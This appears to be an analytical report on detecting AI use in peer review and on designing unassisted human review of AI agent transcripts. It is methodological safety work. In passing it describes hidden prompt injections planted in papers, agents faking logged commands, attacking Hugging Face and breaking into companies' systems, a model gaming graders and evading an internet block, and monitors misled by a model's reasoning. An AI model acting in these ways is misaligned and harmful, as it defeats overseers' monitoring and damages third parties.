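Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". The phrases normally reach a review only if the reviewer gives the LLM the paper's file, the LLM follows the instruction, and the reviewer submits what it wrote. Most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. But if a reviewer asks an LLM whether a proof is sound and then writes the review in her own words, her text will probably contain neither phrase,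 even if the LLM's answer determined her verdict. An alignment team would worry most about this kind of use.

### Why random phrases protect honest reviewers

ICML's check is based on a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). They rejected searching for words that LLMs use more often than people do, for three reasons. A reviewer who naturally uses those words would face an accusation every time. People's writing also changes, partly because they read so much AI text. And even a small error rate produces false accusations when organisers check tens of thousands of reviews.

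Drawing a phrase at random avoids these problems. Suppose the dictionary has N phrases and an honest reviewer, who hasn't seen the hidden instruction, happens to use m of them. The chance that the organisers drew one of her m phrases is m/N, whatever her style. The guarantee comes from the draw, so it requires no assumptions about how people write. For a whole conference, the organisers can add up the chances for all the reviews:

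P(at least one false flag) ≤ (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …) / N

The organisers can count the dictionary phrases in each review before looking up which ones they drew. If the total across reviews is too high, they set aside the reviews or phrases that contribute most to it. The usual correction for multiple tests, which divides the permitted error equally among the reviews, can make the check useless. With 109,989 possible phrases, 10,000 reviews and a 5% limit on the chance of any false flag, a review could be flagged only if it contained at most 0.55 of a dictionary phrase. A review that contains its drawn phrase has at least one, so the organisers could never flag anything.

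ICML required a match on two phrases, which makes coincidences much rarer because 170,000 phrases form about 14.4 billion pairs. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. One would get that figure if each of the roughly 53,000 reviews contained about eight dictionary phrases by chance, since eight phrases form 28 pairs:

53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001

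This number covers only coincidental matches and assumes that the reviewer hasn't read the phrases, which is why the check by a person was necessary. A match is evidence only that the reviewer used an LLM at some point while producing the review. Agarwal and colleagues say they make no claim about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### Why the flags and the survey disagree

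ICML's organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM. Much of the gap between these figures comes from their different denominators.

| What the rate measures | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged reviews, among all main-track reviews | 795 | about 91,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged reviews, among reviews under the ban | 795 | about 53,000 | 1.5% |
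| Flagged reviewers, among reviewers under the ban | 506 | about 11,000 | 4.6% |
| Reviewers who admitted use, among survey respondents under the ban | 165 | 732 | 22.5% |

The 1% figure includes reviews by people who were allowed to use an LLM. It is also a share of reviews, whereas the survey result is a share of people. Reviewers under the ban wrote about five reviews each, so someone who used an LLM for one of them is a violator in the survey, but only one in five of their reviews adds to the 1%. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* also confuses units, reporting that about 2% of authors were caught when 2% is the share of papers that ICML rejected. The 398 reciprocal reviewers were about 0.5% of ICML's authors.

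Even when both figures count reviewers, the hidden instructions flagged 4.6%, while 22.5% reported using an LLM in the survey. The survey counted any use, including polishing a sentence, and the hidden instructions miss most such use. Kim and colleagues report that the same test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, where 91.5% of surveyed reviewers said they had used an LLM. If those reviewers used one for every paper, the test detected only about 3% of LLM use. It did better at detecting AI drafting, which 16.2% of surveyed reviewers reported, but even if all the flags came from those reviewers, the test would have caught only about 18% of their reviews.

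The flagged share is therefore a minimum. The survey figure is probably too low as well, partly because the organisers barred reviewers they had already caught from answering. Adding those 506 reviewers back raises the rate from 22.5% to about 26%. Some respondents may have denied using an LLM even though the survey was anonymous, and about one in ten respondents said they were unsure which policy they had been under. Only about 7% of reviewers responded, and people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer, which could have pushed the figure either way.

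The test results also give a rough estimate of how many reviewers under the ban used an LLM, without relying on them to admit it. The test flagged their reviews about half as often as reviews written under the permissive policy. If it caught the same proportion of LLM users in both groups, about 47% of reviewers under the ban used one. That assumption is weak, because reviewers under the ban had a reason to hide their use, which would make 47% too low. Those who broke the rule may also have been unusually careless, which would make it too high.

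### The dispute over hidden prompts at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS handbook forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with LLMs that the conference hasn't approved. To enforce this, the organisers of the 2026 conference hid instructions in papers. The Scientist (2026) reports that some reviewers found the instructions and complained on social media.

One was Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who had eight papers to review. When he found hidden instructions in the first, he assumed its authors had put them there to influence AI reviewers and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion online. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason.

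His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors do hide such text. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) reports that prompts for AI reviewers have reached published papers. NeurIPS prohibits authors from hiding these prompts. Its organisers told The Transmitter, The Scientist's original source, that they were replying to every reviewer who noticed the prompts and asking them not to penalise the papers. This only helps if the reviewer reports the prompt before rejecting the paper.

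Auer also objects on principle: "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four of her assigned papers and in the conference's copy of her own. She argues that reviewers get too much of the blame for peer review's problems because they are its most visible part. The essay *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* calls ICML's earlier check a "sting operation" and objects to the labour of checking every flagged review by hand. It argues that an unbearable workload drives people to LLMs and that rules like these make the work more burdensome.

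Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and co-wrote the paper by Rao and colleagues, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI text. Agarwal and colleagues also appeal to trust, by which they mean authors' trust that reviewers will keep the rules they accepted. For 29% of ICML's main-track papers, authors had insisted on a review without LLMs. If nobody checks, the conference can't honestly tell those authors that it respected their wishes.

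I think the case for checking is stronger than the case against it, but the case for checking secretly is weak. ICML's method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and it still caught 506 people. A laboratory can announce that it checks for AI use without saying which items contain a hidden instruction. The complaint that checking takes too much labour is less convincing. At five minutes each, verifying 795 reviews takes about 66 hours, which is not much when a mistake could get someone's paper wrongly rejected.

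NeurIPS told The Transmitter that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective. Without those details, though, outsiders can't judge the risk of false accusations. The phrases that The Scientist quotes are ordinary academic prose. If every paper contained the same phrases, as Atito's account might suggest, a reviewer could easily write one by chance, and the guarantee from Rao and colleagues wouldn't apply. The guarantee could apply if the organisers drew the phrases at random from a large set, as ICML did.

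The confusion Auer describes would be worse in alignment review, because a hidden instruction in an agent's transcript may be an attack on the agent or an attempt to manipulate its monitors, and a good reviewer should report it. A laboratory that plants such text has to record where it put it, quickly tell any reviewer who finds it that it was planted, and keep a clean copy of the transcript as evidence. Otherwise someone may later investigate the planted text as a real attack.

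### How often text detectors are wrong

Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero analyse the finished text, so organisers don't have to change the item under review. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested both of these commercial products and three open-source detectors. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before reviewers had chatbots. They had LLMs polish those reviews, expand their main points into full reviews, or write new reviews of the same papers. The table shows the share of reviews that three of the detectors labelled as AI-generated. Its results for AI text are from the more varied set of models.

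| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT (open-source) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person | 0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| By a person, then polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| By AI, from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| By AI, with a basic prompt | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| By AI, with an elaborate prompt | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |

The commercial detectors are good at separating AI-written reviews from human ones. But many conferences let reviewers polish their text with an LLM, and wrongly flagging about 3% of those polished reviews is a serious problem. NeurIPS had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, so Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 false accusations if every reviewer polished with AI. Even if only a third did, there would be 750.

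Most of the reviewers a detector flags could be innocent. Suppose a laboratory lets reviewers polish their reviews with AI, all of them do, and 1% of 1,000 reviews are entirely AI-written. Pangram would flag about 10 of the AI-written reviews and about 31 honest ones, so three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. The risk to an honest reviewer also depends on which chatbot she uses. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by one of the Qwen models.

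Reviewers can also unintentionally break a rule that permits AI only for polishing. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs sometimes add arguments when asked to improve a review's wording, particularly if the reviewer attaches the paper or doesn't tell the model to preserve the content. The reviewer may then submit a criticism she never made. Saha and colleagues conclude that no current detector can enforce such a rule.

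A total ban is easier to enforce because any sign of AI in a review is then a violation. But Pangram classed 74.7% of the AI-polished reviews as human, so it would miss most violations that involve polishing. GPTZero missed only 10.5% of the polished reviews, but it also wrongly flagged 1% of the people who had used no AI. An alignment team can ban AI polishing during unassisted review because a verdict for colleagues doesn't need elegant prose. The team would then at least not have to prove how much the AI had changed.

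Even Pangram's perfect record on human writing deserves some caution, because the test reviews are old and the detector may have seen them in training. Kim and colleagues found that it classed only 59% of reviews as human-written even among ICML reviewers who had asked for the ban. Either many of them broke a rule they had wanted, or the detector makes more mistakes on present-day writing, or both. Ordinary grammar correction is a less likely explanation, because Saha and colleagues found that Grammarly-style edits did not cause the same problem.

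Estimates of AI use across a whole conference need similar care. Pangram's developer claimed that AI had fully generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, and Semafor described the same share as "likely AI-generated". Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes many reviews that people had helped write. In their test, Pangram labelled as AI-generated more than nine in ten reviews in which an LLM had expanded a person's main points.

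ICLR used detectors only to decide which papers and reviews its area chairs should examine, and said it would act only if the chairs found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. This protects innocent people and is probably the best use of a detector in peer review. It works less well for an unassisted share, where the organisation needs to know how the reviewer reached her verdict. Even an accurate review breaks the condition if an AI supplied the judgment.

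A longer document gives a detector more text to test, but the extra text may help less if the detector's errors are correlated within one person's writing. Suppose a detector checks a safety review in ten passages, each with a 3% false-flag rate. The chance that it wrongly flags more than half of them is below one in five million if the errors are independent, but could be close to 3% if the reviewer's style triggers the detector everywhere. Saha and colleagues make this point about the NeurIPS position-paper track, which rejected 178 submissions with the help of passage-by-passage detection, though they can't tell from their own data how closely such errors are correlated.

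### Session logs and screen recordings

Text detectors check the final wording for traces of AI, whereas logs can show how the reviewer worked. On a managed device, an organisation can record which programs and websites she opened, what she pasted, and which parts of a transcript she displayed. If she cites a command on line 8,000 of a transcript but never went past line 500, she must have learned about it some other way. A colleague may have mentioned it, so the log is a reason to ask her and not proof of cheating.

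Screen recordings also capture things that a list of websites leaves out, such as an AI answer above ordinary search results. But they take far longer to check. Watching 300 six-minute reviews at normal speed takes 30 hours, while a program can search 300 logs almost immediately. An organisation could check the logs for every session and watch a random sample of recordings, plus any where the log looks odd. Neither method shows what the reviewer does on a private phone, so the physical controls of a supervised room still matter.

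If a laboratory develops its own models and its reviewers normally use the company's assistant, it can also search the assistant's records for long passages from the items they were supposed to read alone. This could catch a reviewer who asked the assistant for an opinion and then wrote the verdict herself, which ICML's hidden phrases usually can't do. The search covers only the company's own systems.

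Respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues suggested that conferences adopt an approved LLM with logging, like the one in the NeurIPS experiment.

These methods intrude on people's privacy to different degrees. A recording can capture a message from a reviewer's doctor, and a search of chatbot records can expose conversations unrelated to the review. The organisation can reduce the harm by recording only during review sessions, on a device used only for reviewing, and by searching chatbot records only for the text of the review items. Someone outside the reviewer's management should handle the results. The organisation should delete the recordings after the audit, both to protect reviewers' privacy and because any stored copy could leak confidential transcripts or code.

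### What a clean audit proves

An organisation that checks 300 reviews and finds no violation still can't conclude that there were none. Let v be the true share of reviews that involve forbidden AI use, and d the share of those violations that the check catches. Each randomly chosen review then has a probability v·d of producing a confirmed violation, and the chance of finding none in n reviews is

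(1 − v·d)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% gives roughly the same 3/n limit as for randomly drawn transcripts, divided by d:

95% upper bound on the violation rate = 3 / (n·d)

| Share of violations caught (d) | Upper bound after 300 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25% | 375 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 0.03 | 33% | 10,000 |

The first row roughly fits ICML's hidden instructions if the only violation is giving the paper to an LLM and pasting in its review. The last row uses the rough 3% estimate for all kinds of LLM use at ICML. A clean result can therefore be strong evidence that reviews weren't copied from an LLM, while telling us almost nothing about whether anyone consulted an AI.

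An organisation has to measure d, the share of violations its check catches, and the best way is to stage violations. It asks some reviewers to use AI on certain items, mixes their reviews with honest ones, and counts how many the auditors catch without being told which are which. If they catch 40 of 50, d is about 0.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.89. Using the lower end is more cautious and raises the bound for 300 clean reviews from 1.25% to about 1.5%. The honest reviews also show how often auditors wrongly accuse reviewers.

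The staged violations must resemble the real ones. ICML's tests before the deadline measured how often LLMs followed the hidden instruction, but not how often reviewers would submit the LLM's wording. Suppose half of real violations are copied reviews, of which the check catches 80%, and half are requests for a second opinion, which it never catches. Then d is 0.4. A laboratory that stages only the copying will estimate d as 0.8 and report a bound half as large as it should be.

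The value of d can also change. Attackers hide instructions in documents too, so developers train models to ignore them, and hidden phrases will probably become less effective as models get more secure. Some ICML survey respondents already considered the method obsolete. The organisation should repeat the staged test for every round of reviews and whenever a widely used model changes.

The formula also assumes that the check has an equal and independent chance of catching each violation, which can be badly wrong in a small team. Suppose ten people write 30 reviews each, and one of them uses AI for all 30. Suppose also that d is 0.2 because a fifth of people who break the rule are careless and are always caught, while the rest never are. An audit of all 300 reviews then has an 80% chance of finding nothing, although the violation rate is 10%, twice the upper bound the formula would give. Checking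 more of the same person's reviews wouldn't help. The organisation would need a second method that catches different behaviour, such as a session log alongside a text detector.

### Penalties and honest answers

The cheapest way to learn about AI use is to ask, but reviewers have little reason to answer honestly if a confession costs them a paper or a bonus. A reviewer who thinks only of her own interests will admit a violation if the penalty for admitting it is smaller than the expected penalty for hiding it:

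penalty for admitting < d × penalty for hiding

For reviewers to be better off on average admitting a violation than hiding it, the penalty for admitting must be less than two days' suspension if the organisation catches 20% of hidden violations and suspends those reviewers for ten days. If it catches only 3%, the limit falls to 0.3 days, so the penalty for admitting has to be close to zero. Raising the penalty for hiding would also encourage reviewers to admit violations, but it would make every false accusation more harmful.

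Organisations should let reviewers report AI use without punishment, at least if they do so promptly, and punish only deliberate concealment. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers describe what they used an LLM for. In alignment review, if a reviewer declares AI use on an item, the organisation should remove that item from its count of unassisted reviews and give it to someone else. In a randomised trial, though, the item should still count in its assigned arm.

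Anonymous surveys can reveal undeclared AI use. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 respondents in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and more than half had concealed their use, so the problem extends beyond unpaid conference reviewers. However, anonymity is hard to provide in an alignment team of ten, where a manager may recognise someone from a single comment.

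One solution is to add chance to the answers. Each reviewer privately flips a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she truthfully answers whether she used AI. A "yes" then reveals very little about her, but the organisation can still estimate the violation rate for the group:

violation rate = 2 × share of "yes" answers − 1

If 60 of 100 reviewers answer "yes", the estimate is that 20% broke the rules. The coin adds so much noise that the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 39%, and with ten reviewers the result would be useless. Pooling answers from several laboratories through an outside organisation would give a better estimate and make it harder for any one employer to identify who had broken the rules.

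## The designs combined in one alignment review programme

In this fictional example, a laboratory is preparing a safety report on a new AI agent. The main evidence is 2,000 transcripts of the agent at work, and the laboratory wants people to judge 300 of them without AI. The arrangements follow what developers and outside evaluators have published about their own reviews. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute increasingly supplements its test scores with transcript analysis, according to the institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

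Ten reviewers share the work. A reviewer needs 10 minutes per transcript with AI tools and 30 minutes without. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 7,500 words in half an hour, so these transcripts are short. Real transcripts can be far longer. In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts from the attack, many millions of tokens long. A person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

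METR reports that its analysis agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private project under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found it hard to check such accounts by hand and couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They also say that the investigation couldn't have been done in the time available without AI, which is surely right. People couldn't have read 300 of those transcripts, but they could have judged some random passages first and compared their verdicts with the agents' accounts.

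### Who holds the list and who audits

The programme separates five roles:

- The model team supplies the transcripts but has no say in which ones people read.
- A custodian holds the list of transcripts, the assignments, the key to the seeded items and the AI findings.
- The reviewers see only the items in front of them.
- An adjudicator settles disagreements.
- An auditor checks the reviewers' compliance and the custodian's work.

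The custodian should come from outside the laboratory, because an employee might come under pressure to repeat an inconvenient draw. The auditor has to be a different person, because a custodian who audited her own work could cover up her mistakes.

Outside evaluators are starting to get the access that a custodian would need. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. It also requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. With such access, a custodian could take the list of transcripts directly from the logging system instead of accepting one from the model team.

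OpenAI's arrangements for a pilot review in July and August were closer to a locked room. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. Both had company escorts and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. These arrangements protect OpenAI's secrets, and similar devices could keep AI tools away from a reviewer. But the company that owns the device also controls its software, so the custodian should check what is on it.

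Money may influence the choice between human and AI review even when the evaluator is independent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and tokens from AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Such an evaluator can have an AI read a transcript for almost nothing, but must pay for every hour of human reading from its donations. Developers who want unassisted review could pay into a common fund for it, so that no evaluator depends on a single company.

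### The order of work

1. The custodian lists all 2,000 transcripts before any AI tool filters or scores them, and publishes a hash of the list.
2. A public random number selects 300 transcripts for unassisted review and another 300 for a comparison arm with AI. The other 1,400 get ordinary assisted review.
3. The custodian randomly gives each reviewer 30 transcripts from each arm.
4. She mixes the same 60 seeded flaws into both arms, so that each reviewer gets six per arm and nobody sees the same flaw twice.
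5. The reviewers read their unassisted items in supervised sessions, on managed devices and without phones.
6. They lock a first judgment on each item, with reasons and a confidence, and the custodian receives its hash.
7. Once a reviewer has locked all her unassisted items, the custodian releases the AI findings on them, and the reviewer gives final verdicts.
8. The adjudicator examines every item on which the first judgment and the AI finding differ.
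9. The auditor repeats the draw from the published number, searches the session logs and watches a sample of the recordings.

The first step matters most, because a random sample can't include transcripts that are missing from the list. Anthropic learned this while investigating cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. People sampling at random from that search's results would have missed it too. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million.

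The custodian can check whether her list is complete with a method from the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added a broader set. To see what was still missing, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. In the example, the custodian could pick 100 of the agent's runs at random from the computing bills and look for each on her list. If she finds all 100, she can be 95% confident that the list is missing fewer than 3% of the runs.

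The logs also have to be genuine. METR estimates that agents deliberately faked commands in more than 7% of its transcripts, so that the log showed one command while the machine ran another. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a laboratory should still take its transcripts from a system the agent can't alter.

In the sessions, reviewers read the agent's commands and their effects before its written reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents and found that they would have missed the worst incident, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The same reasoning could mislead a tired reviewer.

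All reviewers finish their unassisted items before starting the assisted ones, so that they can't learn what the AI tends to flag and apply that to items they are supposed to judge alone. This order slightly weakens the comparison between the arms, since reviewers may have improved by the time they get AI help, but in this programme the unassisted verdicts matter more than the comparison.

The adjudicator sees the arguments on both sides in the same format, without knowing which came from the AI, and doesn't have to produce a consensus. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold, which a single "agree" would have hidden. For Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) published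 both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. The example laboratory should likewise record first judgments, final verdicts and the adjudicator's rulings separately.

### What 300 transcripts and 60 flaws can reveal

With 60 seeded flaws in each arm, the laboratory is likely to detect a difference between assisted and unassisted reviewers only if it is about 22 percentage points or more, by the same sample-size formula as in the ICML example. If one arm missed 15% of the flaws, the other would have to miss about 37%. If the true miss rates were 20% and 30%, the trial would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. The trial can therefore show whether reviewers do much better or much worse with an AI tool than alone, but it would probably miss a smaller difference.

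The seeded flaws are more useful for estimating how much the unassisted reviewers catch. Suppose they find 45 of the 60, or 75%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. This estimate is probably a little too high, because one item in six has a planted flaw, and people who keep finding flaws are likely to stay more alert than people who find none for a week.

A rare failure can easily escape the draw. If a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 transcripts, the chance that it appears among 300 independent draws is

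1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

The example laboratory draws without replacement from exactly 2,000 transcripts, two of which have the fault at this rate, so its chance of drawing at least one faulty transcript is slightly higher, about 28%. Since the reviewers catch only three-quarters of the flaws they read, their chance of finding one is about 21%. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty transcript, they would have to read about 1,550 transcripts without AI, which would take 776 hours.

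Faults this rare do occur. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 speculating about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. In less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model tried to get around a block on its internet access. A sample of 300 outputs would have at most a 3% chance of including one of these attempts. Anthropic found both behaviours with AI tools that screened enormous numbers of transcripts, and people could not realistically read enough to replace those tools.

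The laboratory therefore needs AI screening as well as the random sample. Even together, they will probably miss a rare fault that the AI fails to recognise.

### Which routes of influence stay open

The table shows how each design addresses the four ways AI can shape a verdict. "Prevented" means the design blocks the effect if people follow the procedure, and "measured" means the laboratory can estimate the effect if it has enough seeded items or reviewers.

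| Design | Consulting an AI | Unrequested suggestions | AI selection of transcripts | Habits from past AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw and assignment | Measured | Measured | Prevented | Left open |
| First judgment locked | Left open | Prevented | Left open | Left open |
| Locked-down sessions | Prevented | Prevented | Left open | Left open |
| Rotation | Left open | Left open | Left open | Prevented, in a never-assisted pool only |
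| Compliance audit | Detected | Detected | Detected | Left open |

The designs overlap most where a reviewer consults an AI or sees a suggestion she didn't request. The laboratory's only protections against AI selection are the draw and the auditor's check that the custodian performed it honestly. Only rotation deals with habit, but it is also by far the most expensive design.

### Three sizes of programme

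If reviewers used AI on all 2,000 transcripts, the reading would take 333 hours. The unassisted share takes 150 hours instead of 50, which adds 100 hours. In the medium version, this is little more than a quarter of the extra time, though it is the part most people would think of first.

| Extra hours | Small | Medium | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, draw and assignment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reading without AI (100, 300 and 300 transcripts) | 33 | 100 | 100 |
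| Writing and reading seeded flaws | 50 | 160 | 160 |
| Supervising the sessions | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Final verdicts and disagreements | 16 | 48 | 48 |
| Audit | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Rotation | 0 | 0 | 347 |
| Total | 125 | 376 | 723 |

The medium version is the programme described so far. Each seeded flaw takes two hours to write and check, and the reviewers spend 40 hours reading the seeded items in both arms. A final verdict takes five minutes. One item in ten goes to the adjudicator, who spends half an hour on it. The audit includes 20 staged violations.

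The small version has 100 random transcripts and 20 seeded flaws, all in the unassisted arm, so it can't compare assisted with unassisted review. Its audit is a log search with no staged violations. It is also much worse at finding faults, because a fault present in 1% of transcripts has a 63% chance of appearing among 100 draws, compared with 95% among 300.

The full version adds rotation. Two reviewers never use AI for review, and the other eight work without it for a week before the sessions to get back into practice. Reviewing a transcript without AI takes three times as long, so the eight reviewers' work that week takes 213 hours more than it would with AI. If the other two each spend 100 hours on review between safety reports, working without AI adds another 133 hours. These two can't look at the AI findings even after locking their verdicts, because they would then have had AI assistance,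 so the adjudicator has to compare their verdicts with the findings.

A laboratory with a tight budget should cut rotation first. Rotation costs nearly as much as everything else together, and the evidence that AI habits damage unassisted work is still weak. Two never-assisted reviewers are also far too few to measure how AI use affects reviewers' skill. Without rotation, reviewers may carry the AI's blind spots into unassisted review, but the seeded flaws limit the damage. If a year of AI use has made the reviewers worse at finding flaws, their 75% catch rate on seeded flaws already includes the loss, even though the laboratory can't tell what caused it. This protection covers only flaws like the seeded ones.

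If the laboratory can run only part of the rotation, it should drop the practice week and keep the two reviewers who never use AI assistance, because they would be hard to replace.

Once rotation has been dropped, it is better to shrink the other four designs than to drop another. Dropping the supervised room would save only 20 hours here, because the reviewers work in the same building. The random draw and the locked first judgments should be kept whatever else is cut. Together with 100 unassisted readings, they take about 41 extra hours. Without seeded flaws, however, the laboratory could report only what its reviewers saw and could not estimate how much they had missed.

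### What the safety report could claim

Suppose the laboratory runs the medium version. The reviewers find no sabotage in the 300 real transcripts, in either their first judgments or their final verdicts, and they catch 45 of the 60 seeded flaws. A flawed transcript then has a 15% chance of being in the sample. Taking the cautious end of the interval, the reviewers have a 63% chance of noticing the flaw if it is there. Each flawed transcript therefore has about a 9.4% chance of discovery, and if there are K of them, the chance that all escape is

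(1 − 0.15 × 0.63)ᴷ

This falls to 5% when K is about 30. The safety report could then say:

> We drew 300 of our 2,000 transcripts at random, before any AI system had filtered or scored them. Ten reviewers judged them in supervised sessions without AI tools and recorded their verdicts before seeing any AI findings. They found no sabotage, and they caught 45 of the 60 flaws we had planted among the transcripts. If real sabotage is about as hard to notice as those flaws, we are about 95% confident that no more than 30 of the 2,000 transcripts contain it. Our checks for AI use during the sessions caught 16 of 20 staged violations and found no real ones. All the reviewers had used AI for similar work before, and we don't know how this affected their judgment.

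A clean sample of this size can't support a limit much lower than thirty transcripts, or 1.5% of the total, though that may sound alarming in a safety report. After the small version, with 15 of 20 planted flaws caught, the limit would be about 110. The laboratory may well have good reasons to believe that the true number is zero, such as the AI screening of all 2,000 transcripts. It should present those reasons separately, so that readers can see how much of the case depends on AI.

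The statement reports the audit's raw counts because the clean-audit formula, which would put forbidden AI use below about 2% of reviews, can be badly wrong for a team of ten.

In its pilot risk report, Anthropic attached caveats to its claims in a similar way. It called Claude Opus 4 unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions, and added directly underneath that the model might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare cases. It declined to give a precise probability of catastrophe because it didn't understand well enough how one might happen. The example laboratory can give a number because it is only counting transcripts.

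The contract needs to give an outside evaluator the right to publish all the counts in the statement, since none of them reveals how the laboratory builds its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators in the OpenAI pilot couldn't independently disclose redactions. Under terms like those, a reader couldn't tell whether a catch rate was missing because it was confidential or just because it was embarrassing.

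The same results would not justify the claim "Independent human review confirmed that the agent does not sabotage its users' work." The reviewers may be the laboratory's own employees, and they would probably have missed a rare fault in the past sessions they judged. If the transcripts came from tests, the agent might also behave differently in real use. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 consistently rated transcripts of real use as more realistic than most of its test transcripts.

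The laboratory also could not say that people review as well without AI as with it. If the assisted arm caught 50 of the 60 flaws, AI's advantage would be eight percentage points, with a 95% interval from six points worse to 23 points better. The difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to show that the two arms perform equally well. The laboratory could accurately say that 15% of transcripts had a first review without AI tools, but not that 15% of its review was free of AI influence, because reviewers would still have habits formed by using AI.

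The laboratory should also avoid claims about what the agent believed. In July, Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real companies because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It now says that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. A reviewer reading one of those transcripts without AI could make the same mistake, and so could all ten reviewers. If the reviewers looked for commands that disabled a monitor and found none, the laboratory can say so in its safety report, but it can't say that the agent never wanted to disable one.
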